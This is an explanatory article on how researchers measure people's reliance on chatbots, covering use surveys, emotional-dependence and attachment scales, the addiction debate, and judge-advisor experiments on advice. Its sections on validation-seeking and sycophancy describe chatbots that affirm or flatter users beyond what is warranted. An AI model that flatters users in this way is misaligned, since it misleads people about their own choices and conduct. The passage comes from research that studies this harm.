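# Measuring reliance on conversational AI for emotional support and for decisions

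## How does relying on a chatbot for comfort differ from relying on it for a choice?

Most people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do so to look things up or get work done. A sizeable minority also talk to them about their feelings, their families and what to do next. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety are trying to measure how heavily people rely on these conversations and when that reliance does harm. They need different tools to measure reliance for comfort and reliance for decisions.

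Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister in the same week that an employer offers her a job. One evening she tells a chatbot about the quarrel and types "tell me I was right to be hurt". The next morning she asks it "should I take the job?" Her request for comfort is complete once she feels better, but her question about the job leads to a decision she will act on and live with after the conversation.

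People seem to make a similar distinction themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much several kinds of support would matter to them, from either a chatbot or a person close to them. Participants wanted understanding, care and recognition of their strengths far more from people than from AI, but the researchers found no significant difference for practical advice and new perspectives. These are stated preferences, and many people ask chatbots for comfort anyway.

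### What people do and what they feel

*Reliance* is the behaviour of using what an AI system offers, whether or not that is wise. *Trust* is the belief or feeling that the system is competent or means well. The woman with the job offer may trust the chatbot but ignore its advice, or she may follow its advice at midnight despite distrusting it, because nobody else is awake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time, to lighten their workload or to see what it can do, so reliance does not rise in proportion to trust. A survey of trust is therefore a weak substitute for a record of what people did.

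In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 38% of the UK adults they surveyed trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 48% for online search and 90% for friends and family. On public services, 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat. Across the survey's six topics, weekly chatbot users had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots compared with other respondents. A single survey cannot show whether using chatbots increases trust or whether people who already trust them use them more.

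*Overtrust* means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. *Overreliance* means following AI advice that is wrong or does not serve the user, and the usual research definition also includes handing over a decision the user should have kept. The opposite mistake, *underreliance*, also occurs when people who distrust machines reject good advice.

Dependence takes longer to show than overreliance, which Ibrahim and Collins's group treat as a lapse on a particular occasion. They treat "overdependence" as a habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning, and note that either can occur without the other. For example, a person might follow one piece of bad advice and never use the chatbot again. *Emotional dependence* means needing a chatbot for comfort, company or reassurance, so that its absence distresses the user or it displaces other support. *Decision reliance*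 means letting a chatbot's advice shape or settle a choice, whether or not the advice is good.

People easily confuse *validation-seeking* with *sycophancy*. Validation-seeking is when a user turns to a chatbot to hear that their feelings, views or actions are right, as in "Tell me I was right to be hurt." Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than is warranted. Either can occur without the other, as when a user seeks validation from a model that doesn't give it, or a sycophantic model flatters someone who only wanted a straight answer about a job.

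Researchers measure sycophancy in quite different ways, as Ibrahim and colleagues recount in their work on sycophantic AI. Some count how often a model agrees with false claims, while others count how often it endorses a user's conduct in a quarrel, backs the user's politics, or leaves a slanted description of a situation unchallenged. Ibrahim and colleagues' own experiments compare a chatbot that offers "active affirmation of user views and reasoning" with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and takes no side. The affirming chatbot affirms users whether or not they are in the right, which is a sensible choice for an experiment about hurt feelings, where there is no correct answer to check against.

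### When is it too much?

The main difference for anyone trying to measure reliance is that advice can sometimes be checked against a correct answer, while comfort has none. If a chatbot tells a user that her new contract includes six months' notice when it includes one, anyone can check the contract. Researchers can plant an error like this in an experiment, count how many participants accept it, and call the result overreliance without much argument.

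A chatbot's answer to "Should I take the job?" is harder to check than its reading of a contract clause. Ibrahim and colleagues, writing on overreliance, list career guidance, relationship advice and emotional support as areas with no clear benchmark for a correct answer. They propose judging reliance by its outcome. A user who relied on the chatbot did so appropriately if she reached the outcome she wanted, and overrelied if she didn't. A user underrelied if she went without the chatbot and missed an outcome that only its help would have brought. For advice, researchers may have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

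This is better than having no standard, but outcomes depend partly on luck. The firm may go bankrupt in the spring for reasons that no adviser could have foreseen, and the definition would then count a sensible decision as overreliance. Researchers also can't observe the year she would have spent in her old job. Large samples reduce the effect of luck, since good advice should lead to better outcomes on average, and a comparison group helps researchers estimate what would have happened otherwise. With both, a researcher can at least say what bad advice would look like.

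The quarrel case passes the same test too easily. She wanted to feel better and she did, that night and on the forty nights after it, so each conversation counts as a success on its own. Comfort may contain a false claim, such as that the sister meant to wound her, and one can check that claim in principle, but the comfort itself is neither true nor false. Researchers therefore have to look for excess in the pattern of use, mainly distress when the chatbot is gone, loss of control over its use, and the chatbot taking the place of other people. Questionnaires for emotional dependence turn these signs into scores.

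Single survey questions can give a rough idea of emotional reliance on chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, asked people who used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. About 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 11% chose AI and 59% chose friends and family.

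The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides evidence that some people become distressed when they actually lose access to a chatbot. The institute, which tests AI for the British government, monitored an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their normal hourly number. Many posters described anxiety, low mood and restlessness, and some described losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities. People who post on a forum during an outage are hardly typical of a service's users, so this shows that such distress exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

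None of these signs is decisive by itself. People miss a friend who moves away, and that isn't considered a disorder. A chatbot also can't displace human contact that a person doesn't have. One respondent to the Elon survey described being very isolated because of ill health and relying on AI for social needs. Judging whether that person depends too much on a chatbot requires knowing what they would have had without it, and the job question poses the same difficulty.

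### Asking for both at once

Many real requests seek both comfort and help with a choice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her partner. She has nearly made up her mind, and she would also like to hear that she is not a bad person. If the chatbot replies that she deserves better, it both consoles her and recommends leaving.

The standard instruments can both miss the chatbot's influence on a decision that may change her life. Experiments on advice commonly record how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice. She was leaning towards leaving before she typed anything, so this method would record no change, even though she might have stayed another year without the reassurance. A questionnaire on dependence would cover how she copes without the chatbot, and she would score low if this was her only such conversation.

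Two respondents to the Elon survey describe a mixture of the two kinds of reliance. One writes to ChatGPT about arguments over intimacy instead of discussing them with friends, and reports, "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning." Another tells the chatbot about a troubled relationship and asks how to fix it and "what did I do wrong?" The topic is the same, but this request is close to the opposite of seeking validation. The topic of a conversation therefore does not show which kind of reliance is involved. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues list two risks under personal advice. In the short term, a user may accept flattering advice on love or work without scrutiny. In the long term, a person's self-worth may come to depend on a chatbot's approval.

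### How many people ask, and how the question changes the count

Surveys of these uses give figures from 4% to 68%, mostly because they asked different people different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a large panel of US adults about a list of purposes. In *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2025), the polling company Verian asked about advice in general. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) ran a nationally representative survey of younger people for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, and RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the headline figures. Gallup ran its survey in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

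| Source | Who answered | The use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | "For emotional support or advice" | 10% (20% of chatbot users) |
| Pew Research Center | The same people | "For companionship" | 4% (8% of chatbot users) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2,028 people in the UK | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
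| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, including "help with important decisions" | 31% of weekly users |
| Verian | 1,427 adults in Great Britain, December 2025 | Advice "of some kind (legal, financial, or personal)" | 21% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Gault, on Gallup | More than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 | Asking AI for advice | 68% |
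| Gault, on Gallup | The same people | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 4,031 US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven purposes, from company when lonely to amusement | 27% |

Someone who says yes to a survey question about "emotional support or advice" may have wanted either. The UK item from Enock and Margetts is more of a problem because it gives talking through relationship problems and getting help with important decisions as examples of the same activity. Gallup counted advice and companionship separately and found advice about twice as common.

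The term "companion" is also used inconsistently. An *AI companion* is a chatbot designed for, or used as, a friend, partner or confidant. Enock and Margetts asked about companion platforms such as Replika and Character.AI, and 20% of their sample had tried one, nearly a third of those only once or twice. The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used an ordinary chatbot for at least one of seven purposes as a companion user. Two-thirds of these users had used it to entertain themselves, about 38% (roughly 10% of adult internet users) had asked for advice on personal matters, and only 20% (about 5% of adult internet users) had turned to it for company when lonely. That last figure is close to Pew's 4% for companionship, so the American surveys agree rather well when their questions are similar. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*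 shows that many of these companion users also consult chatbots about decisions: 67% for health and lifestyle advice, 41% for financial questions and 39% for career or education.

Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for researchers. Of their respondents, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos poll for the BBC that they cite. Their figure of 31% of weekly users is about 21% of the whole sample, and the share of the British public is probably lower still.

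Two patterns seem more reliable than any single percentage. Young people are more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, with Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reporting twice the rate among adults under 30 as among all adults. The habit is also growing, at least among young Americans, from 13.1% in one survey to 19.2% in a similar RAND survey a year later. It may also be more common among people in distress. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

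All of these figures count use, not dependence, and they can't be used to tell how use affects people. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but this may be because lonely people seek out chatbots. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to chatbots by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, that is evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. Researchers often report the difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people with an affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale,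 and people with a neutral one rated theirs at 5.70, a d of 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the affirming group about 56% of the time.

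## How do questionnaires measure emotional dependence?

People filling in a questionnaire on emotional dependence rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists call each statement an *item*, and the list with its scoring rule a *scale*. A person's score is the sum or average of their answers. If the items all measure the same thing, using several gives a steadier result than a single question, because quirks of wording tend to cancel out. Researchers have published at least ten scales of dependence on AI or attachment to it since 2024, and scales with similar names often contain quite different questions.

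### How researchers build and test a scale

In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps to build the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). They first interviewed 52 adults in China who had an emotional relationship with a chatbot, which 35 described as a romance and 17 as a friendship. They turned the interviews into 51 statements, asked three experts to rate each statement for relevance and clarity, and dropped two statements. They then gave 673 Chinese chatbot users the remaining 49.

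Researchers use *factor analysis* to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If the people who would be heartbroken when a chatbot forgot them also get scared when it seems about to leave, one underlying tendency, or *factor*, may explain both answers. Each item has a *loading* on each factor, which is roughly how closely answers to the item follow that factor, with 0 meaning no link. The HAABI item "If the AI disappears, I would feel like I had lost an important person" has a loading of 0.68 on one factor and 0.23 or less on the other three. Chen and colleagues chose the name "separation anxiety" for that factor, since factor analysis only groups the items and doesn't name the groups.

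For this step the team randomly split into two halves the 474 people who saw their chatbot as a confidant, friend, partner or relative. An *exploratory* analysis of the first half found four factors and left 20 items. The factors were separation anxiety, emotional realism (the belief that the connection is genuine), emotional investment (confiding in the chatbot and comforting it) and romantic intimacy. A *confirmatory* analysis then tested whether the same grouping fitted the second half. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.90, the four-factor model scored 0.919 and a single-factor model scored 0.827.

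The team also removed every reverse-scored item, such as a statement that the AI is just a program, because these items clustered together only on account of their reversed wording, a common problem. But agreeing with any of the 20 remaining items raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with whatever she reads will get a high score.

*Internal consistency* is the degree to which answers to the items agree with one another. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha:

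α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much answers differ from person to person. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers generally accept an alpha above 0.70. The full HAABI has an alpha of 0.905, and its four parts range from 0.76 to 0.82.

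A high alpha is easy to over-read because a scale can reach one by having many items or very similar ones. With 20 items, HAABI needs an average correlation between items of only about 0.32 to reach its alpha of 0.905. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.) *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* reports an alpha of 0.948 for a five-item measure given to 1,622 adolescents, which requires an average correlation of about 0.78. Either the five items were nearly the same question, or many respondents ticked the same box for every item, and neither would make the scale a better measure of dependence.

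A scale has *validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. One way to test this is to compare the new scale with an older one on a related subject. HAABI scores correlate at 0.54 with anxious attachment to AI, so the two overlap but are not the same. Researchers can also compare groups that ought to differ. People who saw their chatbot as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 on HAABI, those who saw it as a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. These gaps are very large, but the test is rather easy to pass, because people who call a chatbot their romantic partner are unlikely to deny feeling close to it. A harder test is whether scores predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how people cope during an outage. Chen and colleagues could not test this because they surveyed people only once and relied entirely on self-reports.

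### Scales adapted from addiction research

Many researchers adapted existing questionnaires about phones and the internet by changing the name of the technology. The five-item AI Dependence Scale used in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* comes from a smartphone addiction scale. One item covers failed attempts to cut down, and another covers feeling "anxious and upset" without AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) adapted items from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Yu, Chen and Yang, 2024), along with related items, for a study of young adults. The items on problematic use cover becoming "fully absorbed", opening a chatbot without meaning to, putting off tasks, losing sleep and hiding how much one uses it.

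Most of these items don't measure what the person wants from the chatbot. A programmer who can't work without a coding assistant and a widower who talks to a companion every night could both report feeling upset when they lose access, and would get the same score.

Even a subscale named "emotional dependence" may not measure a need for comfort or company. The AIDep-22, a 22-item scale for students, has such a subscale, but its items measure how students feel about losing a tool. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives a sample item: "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI." A student might well feel that way the night before an essay is due without ever having told a chatbot about her feelings. The items focus on loss because, as *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* explains, the researchers adapted them from mobile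 phone addiction scales, which ask about anxiety when the phone is out of reach.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale mixes the two kinds of reliance more thoroughly. Its eight items produce one score, and according to *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* they cover getting information, emotional support and everyday decisions. A woman who consults a chatbot about every job offer could therefore get the same total as a woman who consults it after every quarrel. The paper treats the scores as a degree of reliance and not as evidence of addiction, which seems wise. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns more generally that scales built on addiction symptoms risk "confounding emotional and functional dependence". Scales with separate scores for the two, such as the LLM-D12, try to avoid this.

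### Scales of attachment and bonding

Attachment theory began as an account of infants' bonds with their parents. An attachment figure is someone a person turns to when distressed, relies on as a base for exploring the world, and would be hurt to lose. Psychologists describe adults' attachments by their *anxiety*, which is worry that the other person does not care enough, and their *avoidance*, which is discomfort with closeness. In 2025, Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Japan published a scale that applies both to AI. One anxiety item reads "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me", and an avoidance item reads "I prefer to keep distance from the AI". Chen and colleagues used seven of the scale's items to check their own items.

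High anxiety scores on this scale reflect a wish for reassurance about the relationship, and low avoidance scores reflect comfort with closeness, but neither is quite the same as dependence. Suppose the woman from the earlier example now talks to a chatbot about her sister every evening and never doubts that it will be kind to her. She would score low on both dimensions, as would someone in a secure marriage, but she might still be desperate if the service shut down.

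The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto tested on 1,259 people, comes closer to measuring one of the signs of excess. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, describes its three parts as emotional closeness, moral regard for the AI, and "social substitution", meaning AI interaction in place of human contact. HAABI has no items on substitution, but it covers distress at loss well. Four of its five separation anxiety items concern a chatbot that disappears, forgets the user or seems about to leave her, and the fifth concerns getting angry when it fails to understand. In the interviews, 33 of the 52 people described distress over a chatbot's absence or lost memory. One found that the AI no longer knew her after she changed phones, and compared this to losing a close friend.

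A high HAABI score does not mean that the bond is harmful, as Chen and colleagues note. People with higher scores were also more likely to say that talking to their AI gave their lives meaning or made them more optimistic, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.32 for the separation anxiety items alone and 0.56 for emotional realism. The total score therefore mixes something close to dependence with something closer to enjoying a relationship, and a researcher interested in dependence would do better to report the separation anxiety items separately.

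Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, aimed to measure emotional dependence separately from task use and time spent. They tested a five-item scale on 5,855 people, by far the largest sample among these scales, and found a single factor. The items worked the same way for both sexes and at different stages of schooling, so researchers can compare scores between those groups. The conference abstract describes the reliability as strong but gives neither the coefficient nor the five items. Without the items, readers can't tell whether the scale measures distress, fondness or habit, and the large sample does little to settle this.

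### Distress, liking and amount of use

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), a study of Character.AI users, combines all of these in one score. Its Chatbot Intensity Scale averages seven items, including minutes of use per day, the number of chatbots a person can confide in, pride in using them, and regret if they disappeared. The table groups items from this scale and the others by what they measure.

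| What agreement records | Item | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at loss | "If the AI disappears, I would feel like I had lost an important person" | HAABI |
| Distress at loss, of a companion or a tool | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | AI Dependence Scale, as Milton and colleagues adapted it |
| Mild regret at loss | "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" | Chatbot Intensity Scale |
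| Loss of control | Having tried and failed to cut down | AI Dependence Scale |
| Liking | "Thinking about the AI makes me feel all warm and cozy" | HAABI |
| Wanting reassurance | "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me" | Waseda attachment scale |
| Frequency of confiding | "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI" | HAABI |
| Frequency alone | "Interacting with character chatbots is part of my everyday activity" | Chatbot Intensity Scale |

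The Character.AI users' answers varied with the strength of the wording. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 5.01 for being sorry if the chatbots were gone, but 3.59, slightly on the disagreeing side, for feeling "out of touch" after a while without them. Most people would be sorry to lose a favourite café, so the milder item mainly measures liking, even though it mentions loss.

Critics of an older scale for Facebook use had argued that heavy use and emotional connection are different things, so the researchers tested whether their seven items measured one factor or two. Separating behaviour from attitude gave a statistically significant improvement in fit, raising the comparative fit index from 0.96 to 0.98. But the two factors correlated at 0.88, so people high on one were nearly always high on the other. The results hardly changed either way, and the researchers kept a single score.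 On its own, this is only weak evidence that amount of use and felt connection are separable.

Time spent with a chatbot and dependence on it are much more distinct in Chen and colleagues' data. Among their 474 emotionally involved users, daily time with the chatbot correlated at only 0.27 with the HAABI total and 0.17 with separation anxiety. Squaring the second figure shows that time accounts for about 3% of the variation in separation anxiety. The share of a person's conversations that were emotional correlated more strongly with the HAABI total, at 0.44. Some of the contrast with the Character.AI study is technical. Correlations between factors are higher because they remove random error in the answers, while correlations in a sample that excludes people who treat chatbots as tools are lower because there is less variation to explain. Even allowing for both, hours of use are a poor substitute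 for asking about distress. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in managing one's emotions.

### Validation-seeking

None of these scales gives a separate score for validation-seeking. HAABI has an item about sharing one's feelings when in distress, but a person may do that to be heard, to calm down or to get advice. The attachment anxiety items come closer, since they concern wanting something from the AI's replies, but they cover wanting affection, which differs from wanting the AI to say one was right in an argument.

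Milton and colleagues asked about validation, but in a part of their survey on 15 design features rather than in a dependence scale. Participants rated how their use changed because of "how the AI chatbot validates or supports my thoughts and feelings". People who called themselves dependent typically answered that it somewhat increased their use, while others typically answered that it had no effect. Of the 15 features, which included speed, memory, a human-like manner and constant availability, only validation clearly distinguished the two groups.

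That result makes the gap in the scales more of a problem, though a single question is weak evidence. Its phrase "validates or supports" covers two things, and support may include disagreeing kindly. People also may not know why they use a chatbot more. A usable scale would need items on behavior such as asking again until the chatbot agrees, or choosing it over a friend because the friend might disagree. Researchers would then have to show that these items form a separate factor from wanting comfort.

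### People who call themselves dependent but disagree with the items

Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, recruited between June and August 2025 through Prolific and a newsletter for interns. When asked directly whether they were dependent on AI chatbots, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly. The researchers compared these 74 with the other 216 on items from the existing scales. Overall, both groups were on the "disagree" side of every dependence measure.

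The self-described dependent group's median (middle) answers were mostly low and close to those of the other group. For "I rely too much on AI chatbots", on a four-point scale, the dependent group had a median of 2, or "disagree", and the others had 1. The medians were the same for feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without a chatbot. For being "emotionally dependent", on a five-point scale, the median was 1 in both groups. The one clear exception was becoming "fully absorbed", where the dependent group had a median of 3 out of 4 and the others had 1.

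The items still put people in roughly the right order, since answers to the ones that distinguished the two groups correlated at 0.39 to 0.50 with how dependent people said they were. That is enough for a trial, which only has to compare average scores between groups, but not for setting a *cut-off*, a score above which someone counts as dependent.

A natural cut-off on a four-point scale is the midpoint, 2.5, because people above it agree more than they disagree. The typical self-described dependent user in this study would fall below it, so the survey would show very little dependence. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 would separate the typical members of the two groups on several items, but it would label people dependent who still disagreed with the statements. A cut-off chosen in one sample also would not suit another. Chen and colleagues' emotionally involved users averaged 4.02 out of 5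 on separation anxiety. But when the young Americans were asked whether losing access would be more than they could bear, the median answer was 1 out of 5, even among those who called themselves dependent.

Even small error rates in a cut-off can produce many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 5% of users are dependent, and a cut-off catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 40 who are dependent and 95 who are not, so about seven in ten flags would be false alarms. To know these error rates, researchers need an independent standard, such as a clinical interview. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses a student version of the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which has no clinical cut-off, and treats the score as a matter of degree.

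However, the 74 people's own description should not be taken as that standard, because only five of them used chatbots for companionship. When asked what dependence meant, participants wrote mostly about frequent use, saving time, handing over schoolwork or decisions, and feeling that their own skills were fading. The questionnaire may have encouraged this broad reading by mentioning that people are "dependent" on glasses to see. Some answers did describe emotional dependence, including one from a participant who felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. But for most of the group, the mismatch arises because the items measured a different kind of dependence from the one they had in mind. The study gives a strong reason not to use addiction-style scales on people who rely on AI for tasks, but much less evidence about whether the scales work for people who rely on it for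 comfort.

### The dispute over addiction

Most of the studies of emotional dependence covered by the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) borrow from addiction research to measure it. Researchers who study behavioural addictions such as gambling commonly look for six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes increasing amounts to have the same effect, causes withdrawal when it stops, conflicts with the rest of their life, and returns after they try to quit. A diagnosis requires more than a list of symptoms. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, for example, requires that gaming seriously impair a person's life, normally for at least a year. The review notes that no official diagnosis exists for chatbots.

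Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", mainly because they see too little evidence of harm or impairment. The way researchers have built the scales makes this objection hard to answer. If a team takes a list of addiction symptoms, replaces "smartphone" with "AI" and finds that some people score higher than others, it hasn't shown that the high scorers have an addiction, because it assumed the addiction when it chose the items.

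The weakness of the research also supports the critics. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, appraised 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it, and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and rated the studies alone and kept no complete record of the searches, so another reviewer might select or rate them differently. Yan also found that terms such as attachment, reliance and problematic use refer to different processes, as the questionnaire items themselves show.

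Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics with users' own accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They looked for the components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, in 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were. They describe three types of addiction: escapist roleplay, attachment to a chatbot as a friend or lover, and endless rounds of questions and answers. In a University of British Columbia article, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Karen Shen calls the paper "the first to make a strong case for AI addiction".

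The posts are evidence against one version of the objection, because some people report conflict with the rest of their lives and failed attempts to stop without a questionnaire suggesting those words to them. But the researchers chose posts whose writers already used the language of addiction, so the sample can't show how common the problem is or whether addiction explains it better than, say, loneliness or depression. Nobody interviewed the writers to check how badly their lives had suffered. The third type, the compulsive questioner, may not be emotionally dependent, so a "chatbot addiction" scale built on all three types would again mix reliance for comfort with reliance for information.

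Some psychiatrists defend the addiction model on clinical grounds. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that the model helps explain how intensive chatbot use might destabilise people vulnerable to psychosis. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, is more cautious, reviewing risk factors for compulsive use in vulnerable people without proposing a formal diagnosis.

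Present evidence favors the critics in the argument about diagnosis. In Milton and colleagues' survey, even people who called themselves dependent had median scores of 1 on the items closest to impairment, which covered lost sleep, lost interest in other activities and damaged relationships. Most of the sample used chatbots for tasks, so the survey can't rule out impairment among heavy users of AI companions. Researchers would need to give those users the same items and check their answers against sleep records, work or the accounts of people who live with them.

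The attachment model faces a similar test. Chen and colleagues caution that attachment theory assumes a conscious human partner, and they prefer the neutral word "bond". When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users described grief, but that doesn't necessarily mean their attachment had been unhealthy. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes testing whether a person's difficulty in adapting to the loss of one particular AI predicts lasting distress or disruption to daily life, beyond what the strength of her attachment and her general dependence on AI would predict. Researchers can't test this with a questionnaire given only once, but they could give one to users of a companion AI before a planned shutdown and follow them for some months.

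## How do experiments measure reliance on advice?

Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by asking people the same question twice, once before they see the advice and once after. This *judge-advisor design* comes from research in the 1990s on how people take advice from one another. In studies of AI, the participant is the "judge", who makes the decision, and the AI system is the "advisor", which can only make suggestions.

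Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the design with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, in three steps:

1. The participant read the review alone, called it genuine or fake, and rated their confidence.
2. The AI's verdict appeared. For half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict.
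3. The participant kept or changed the first answer and rated their confidence again.

Participants earned 12 cents for every correct answer on top of a fixed payment of €5.83, so they had a reason to follow advice they thought was good and ignore the rest. The AI, a fairly simple text classifier, was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. They needed plenty of errors to study how people handle them. Because this made the advice no more accurate than guessing, the experiment can't show how much the AI would help in ordinary use.

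Unless researchers record a person's answer before she sees the advice, they can't tell whether the advice influenced her final answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a person whose final answer is close to the advice may have changed her mind a great deal or may have thought so all along. Two competent readers of the same X-ray, for example, will often agree even if neither has heard the other's opinion. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. The clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but its influence on the quality of their decisions varied a lot between studies.

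In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) reviewed 71 studies published from 2018 to 2023 and found that only 36 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. The most common measure, used in 29 of the studies, was how often the final answer matched the AI's. Eckhardt and colleagues see a trade-off in asking for a first answer, because few people outside a laboratory write down their own answer before looking at the AI's. Doing so may also make participants think harder than they normally would, and so rely on the AI less.

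### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the woman with the job offer is deciding what salary to ask for. She first thinks of £40,000, a chatbot suggests £50,000, and she settles on £44,000. She has moved £4,000 of the £10,000 between her first figure and the chatbot's, so her weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the suggestion, and 1 would mean she adopted it in full.

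*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also uses the weight to infer how precise people believe the advice is. If people average their own estimate with the advice according to how precise they believe each to be, a weight of w implies that they treat the advice as w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. The woman's weight of 0.4 would mean she treats the advice as about two-thirds as precise as hers. At 0.5 she would give the two equal weight, and at 1 she would ignore her own estimate. This interpretation holds only if people combine estimates in that way. Someone who splits the difference out of habit would get the same score as someone who weighed the evidence and judged the two equally precise.

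The formula can give weights below 0 or above 1. If the chatbot's suggestion made her lower her figure to £38,000, her weight would be −0.2, and if she went beyond the suggestion to £52,000, it would be 1.2. When the advice is close to the first answer, even a small change can produce a large weight. Had the chatbot suggested £40,100 and she settled on £40,500, her weight would be 5, although she moved by only £500. Researchers have to decide whether to drop such cases or cap them at 0 and 1, and in a small sample that choice can noticeably change the average.

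Campagner and colleagues list a version of the formula that drops minus signs. This removes the negative weights, but it gives a fall to £38,000 the same score of 0.2 as a rise to £42,000, and so counts a move away from the advice as reliance on it. Group averages can also be misleading, because an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it.

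For a study of sycophancy, the worst problem arises when the chatbot agrees with the user. If it had told her that £40,000 was right, the denominator would be zero and her weight of advice would be undefined, even though she might have left the conversation much surer of a figure that was too low.

### Switching and the two ratios

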